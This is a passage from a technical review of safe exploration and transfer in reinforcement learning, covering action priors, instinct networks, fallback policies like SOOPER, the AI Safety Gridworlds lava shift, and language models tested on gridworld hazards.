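With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, a perfect prior leaves 5% of the unsafe exploratory actions, while a prior with C = 0.9 leaves 18%. The formula excludes harmless actions that the prior wrongly marks as unsafe, because these errors only slow learning.

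In the 21 by 24 grid, the agent learned a fifth task over 2,000 episodes using a prior from four solved tasks. Averaged over ten runs, agents with this prior hit obstacles less often and learned better than the same agents without it. Agents using one competing method started slightly better but stayed so cautious that they hardly improved.

In Island Navigation, the agent first solved four tasks with random goal positions. In the new task, it entered the water less often, on average over 15 runs, than A2C, DQN and SARSA (a relative of Q-learning that updates with the action the agent actually takes next).

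The third test used Safety Gym's Goal task with 12 hazards and only three runs. The algorithm again earned more reward and was safer with the prior than without it. A Lagrangian version of PPO was much safer still, but it earned little reward. That method used the cost signal directly, while the algorithm with the prior had to infer the danger. The prior's influence also shrank by 5% per episode, so after 100 of the 1,000 episodes it had fallen to 0.6% of its starting level.

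### When the prior blocks too much

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that such a prior can stop an agent from exploring at all. The prior labels an action unsafe if its value is below the average for that state. Unless all the values are equal, at least one action is labeled unsafe, even in the middle of an empty room.

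This need not cause trouble in an exact table. Far from any obstacle, no action has a pseudo-reward, so all values can stay at 0 and none is below the average. But a neural network almost never gives exactly equal values. On the lava grids that Doan and colleagues used, the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward. If a small error puts "forward" below the average in an empty cell, the agent picks it for one random move in three but carries out only 5% of those picks, so it moves forward in fewer than 2% of its random moves. The only reward is at the goal, so the agent may never receive any.

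Their remedy is to ask first whether the *state* is dangerous, and to use the prior only if it is. A state counts as dangerous if it is a violation itself or if some action there could lead to one. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, places each observation in a space where distance reflects danger. For two observations at distance D, the training loss is

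D² if both are safe or both are unsafe, and max(0, 10 − D²) otherwise

This is *contrastive learning*. Training lowers the loss by moving observations of the same kind closer together and observations of different kinds farther apart. At a distance of 2, a pair of the same kind has a loss of 4, and a pair of different kinds has a loss of 6. A second loss term trains the network to reconstruct the image.

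The agent stores 100 codes from unsafe states it has encountered. At each step, it compares the current code with ten of them. If the average distance is below 2.5, it applies the prior. Otherwise, it takes the action its policy proposed.

Doan and colleagues tested this on three grids, with one, two and three lava crossings, using three random seeds. The agent with only the prior stayed near the start and earned nothing. The agent with the extra check reached the goal and earned more than all the other methods on the grids with one and three crossings. It touched lava much less often than an ordinary DQN, but more often than the agent with only the prior.

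The evidence for transfer is limited. The grids with one and two lava crossings were among the four environments that supplied the prior, so only the grid with three crossings tested the prior in a new environment. The autoencoder trained only on the grid with one crossing but still separated safe and unsafe states on the other two, which is better evidence that knowledge of what lava looks like can carry over. The results on two and three crossings varied greatly between runs.

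### A second policy that takes over

Blocking an action leaves the agent to choose another, which may be no safer if the agent is a robot already moving towards a hazard. Some methods therefore also carry over a safe way to act.

#### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, pair the policy with an "instinct" network that can override it. The instinct observes the situation and the policy's proposed action, and puts out an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The robot then does

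m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

At m = 1, the policy has full control. At m = 0.5, a proposal to drive forward and an equally strong instinct to reverse cancel out, and the robot stops.

Training takes place in two phases on one task. The policy first learns the task without hazards. Grbic and Risi then freeze it, add hazards and train the instinct while the policy drives into them. This requires a setting where mistakes are acceptable. The instinct's reward at each step is

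(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress towards the goal. For a progress of 0.01, the instinct gets 0.15 if it leaves the policy alone, 0.075 if it takes half the control and −14.85 if it lets the policy into a hazard.

As printed, the formula gives no penalty for contact with a hazard when m = 0. It also gives a positive reward when the robot moves away from the goal inside a hazard, because r is then negative. The frozen policy heads for the goal, which may be why neither loophole visibly affected the results.

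Grbic and Risi trained the instinct on a Safety Gym Goal task with 24 hazards, then combined it with an untrained policy on two new tasks. In one, the robot had to press the right button among eight randomly placed hazards, and in the other it had to push a box into a goal beyond a block of 20 hazards. They gave goals and buttons separate sensors so the robot could not treat a button as a familiar goal. The hazards produced the same sensor readings in all tasks.

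On the button task, the robot with the instinct had a median of 608 hazard contacts per run across ten training runs. Each run had about 65,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so it touched a hazard roughly once every 107 episodes. A new policy without an instinct made contact far more often. A policy that had already trained on the Goal task with hazards was safer than the new one but much less safe than the robot with the instinct. That robot moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward on the button task, while its median reward on the box task was similar to the others'. The contact counts exclude those from the instinct's own training, which was about as long.

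#### A hand-written safe policy

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) transfer only the ability to recognise danger and hand-code the safe behaviour. Their agent first explores a 10 by 10 grid with one moving obstacle for 4,000 episodes, choosing 60% of its moves at random. A classifier then learns to recognise states from which the agent collided within two steps. Its inputs are the directions of the agent and the obstacle and the distance between them. Because these don't depend on the map, the classifier can work on a new map.

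The new maps are 15 by 15 grids with blocked cells and a moving obstacle. When the classifier predicts danger, the agent stops exploring and follows a fixed rule: wait if the obstacle is approaching, or move out of its path. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes.

| Map | Q-learning | Q-learning with safe policy | SARSA | SARSA with safe policy |
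|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the safe policy also reached the goal more often. With Q-learning on the first map, the success rate rose from 67.9% to 86.0%.

However, only the safe policy could "do nothing" and wait for the obstacle to pass, so this extra action may explain some of the difference. With Q-learning, the method prevented about 844 collisions across the three maps, but the early training would have caused more than that if over about 21% of its 4,000 episodes ended in a collision. Entezami and colleagues assume that these early collisions are harmless, as in a simulator.

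#### A cautious policy as a fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a complete policy that is safe but not very good, for example one from a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try something better as long as the old policy could still take over within the cost budget. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + highest plausible cost of taking the action and then following the old policy < budget

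Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and there is no discounting. If the second term is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may go ahead. If it is 16, the total is 26 and the old policy takes over. The estimate includes an extra amount where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain, so the old policy takes over less often as the agent collects data.

The agent plans in its own simulation, where an episode ends whenever the old policy would have to take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the old policy would earn from that point. If that estimate is 5, the agent has reason to avoid the takeover only if its own safe plan is worth more than 5. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the final reward, a choice that caused survival and termination bias in other methods.

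Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the old policy is safe in every version of the environment that the agent considers possible. If the simulator left out a hazard, the proof does not apply. The budget also limits only the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it.

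In five simulated tasks, the old policy came from an environment with different dynamics. Over five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and no competing method that also did so earned clearly more reward. A real remote-controlled race car, trained with SOOPER to reach a goal behind three tyres, also stayed within the limit throughout training and ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the old policy. These experiments changed the physics but kept the same goal, so they do not test whether caution carries over to a new goal.

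### When the hazards move

The methods differ in what has to stay the same:

| Method | What has to stay the same | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Survival network (Van Molle and colleagues) | The look of obstacles | Wanted colour, obstacle positions |
| Prior from solved tasks (Karimpanal and colleagues) | The effect of each action in each state | Goal |
| Prior with state check (Doan and colleagues) | The look of lava | Number of lava crossings |
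| Instinct network (Grbic and Risi) | Sensor readings near hazards | Task, hazard layout |
| Danger classifier (Entezami and colleagues) | The obstacle's way of moving | Map, goal |
| Fallback policy (Wendl and colleagues) | Task, safety of the old policy | Dynamics |

Knowledge that depends on position can become dangerous when a hazard moves. On the twelve-cell grid from the beginning, the agent learned to go up from S and then right through the middle row. If both lava cells move up by one row, the second step of that route leads into lava. The Q-table still has a high value for that step and low values for moves into the old lava cells, which are now safe.

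Karimpanal and colleagues tested their prior on four altered versions of the 21 by 24 grid. They used the old prior as a starting point for learning a new one and measured the error in the Q-learning update. On three maps with added or removed obstacles, the old prior clearly lowered the initial error. On the fourth, they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right, and the initial error was slightly larger with the old prior than without it. They concluded that the prior does not transfer in general. This error measures how quickly the agent can correct its prior, but not how often it would crash in the meantime.

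#### The lava shift in *AI Safety Gridworlds*

In 2017, Leike and colleagues created a separate test of how agents handle hazards that have moved since training. In their Distributional Shift environment, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, but in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +50, and each step gives −1.

Leike and colleagues describe two ways to pass the lava test. The agent can look for the lava at every step and react, or it can learn a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, which leaves room for the lava to shift slightly. The reward favours neither, because on the training map a route along the edge of the lava earns as much as a wider one of the same length. They found that the standard algorithms of the time had trouble reaching the highest return on their robustness tasks, which include this one.

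The environment has only one training map by design, so "this position is deadly" and "red cells are deadly" fit all the data equally well. A second map with the lava elsewhere would rule out the first explanation.

#### Language models on the shifted map

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on the shifted lava map and on Island Navigation, again without telling them the goal or the dangers. The highest possible scores are about 40 and 45, respectively.

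| Model | Island Navigation | Distributional Shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |

All four models reached the goal on the island with almost no detours. On the shifted lava map, a typical success scored about 40 and a typical death about −55. Based on these scores, the estimated success rate was about a fifth for the two GPT models, about half for the Thinking model and almost zero for the Instruct model.

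The models had never trained on the original map, so their scores on the shifted map do not show a failure to transfer caution. Measuring the effect of the shift would also require their scores on the original map.

The failed episode that Çağatan and Zhao describe has a different cause. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava and went around below it, but moved up too early because it had miscounted the columns and wrongly located itself under the gap. Recognising that lava is dangerous did not prevent this mistake. Newer models may read such grids better.

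Training reversed the pattern on Distributional Shift. The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained directly on the reward started with scores between −60 and −52, but they learned the task at every size, and their test scores were close to their training scores. However, the models did not train only on the original map, so this is not good evidence of transfer.

In Island Navigation, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models confuse water with the goal, since both end the episode. The step penalty strengthens this termination bias, because entering the water after two steps scores about −2, while wandering for all 50 steps scores −50. One run of the largest model reached about +45, but other runs did not.

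### How many environments are enough?

Training on more maps makes it harder for an agent to rely on positions. Grbic and Risi cite a 2019 study of this problem by Kenton and colleagues, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. It combines several networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, with classifiers that recognise dangerous actions. An agent could use this signal to ask for help or switch to a cautious policy when a map looks unfamiliar.

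The number of training maps an agent needs depends on which wrong rules still fit the data, so no single number is enough for every environment. An agent can learn from two maps that lava's location changes, but if the lava was red on both, it cannot learn from them that lava may also be blue.

A designer can more easily calculate how many *test* maps are needed. An agent that fails on 10% of maps has a 4% chance of passing all 30 in a random sample. Thirty straight successes therefore rule out a failure rate much above 10%, and ruling out one much above 1% takes about 300. The agent must not have trained on any of these maps, and they must come from the same source as the maps it will meet later. If the lava changes colour after the test, even 300 successes are weak evidence of how the agent will behave.
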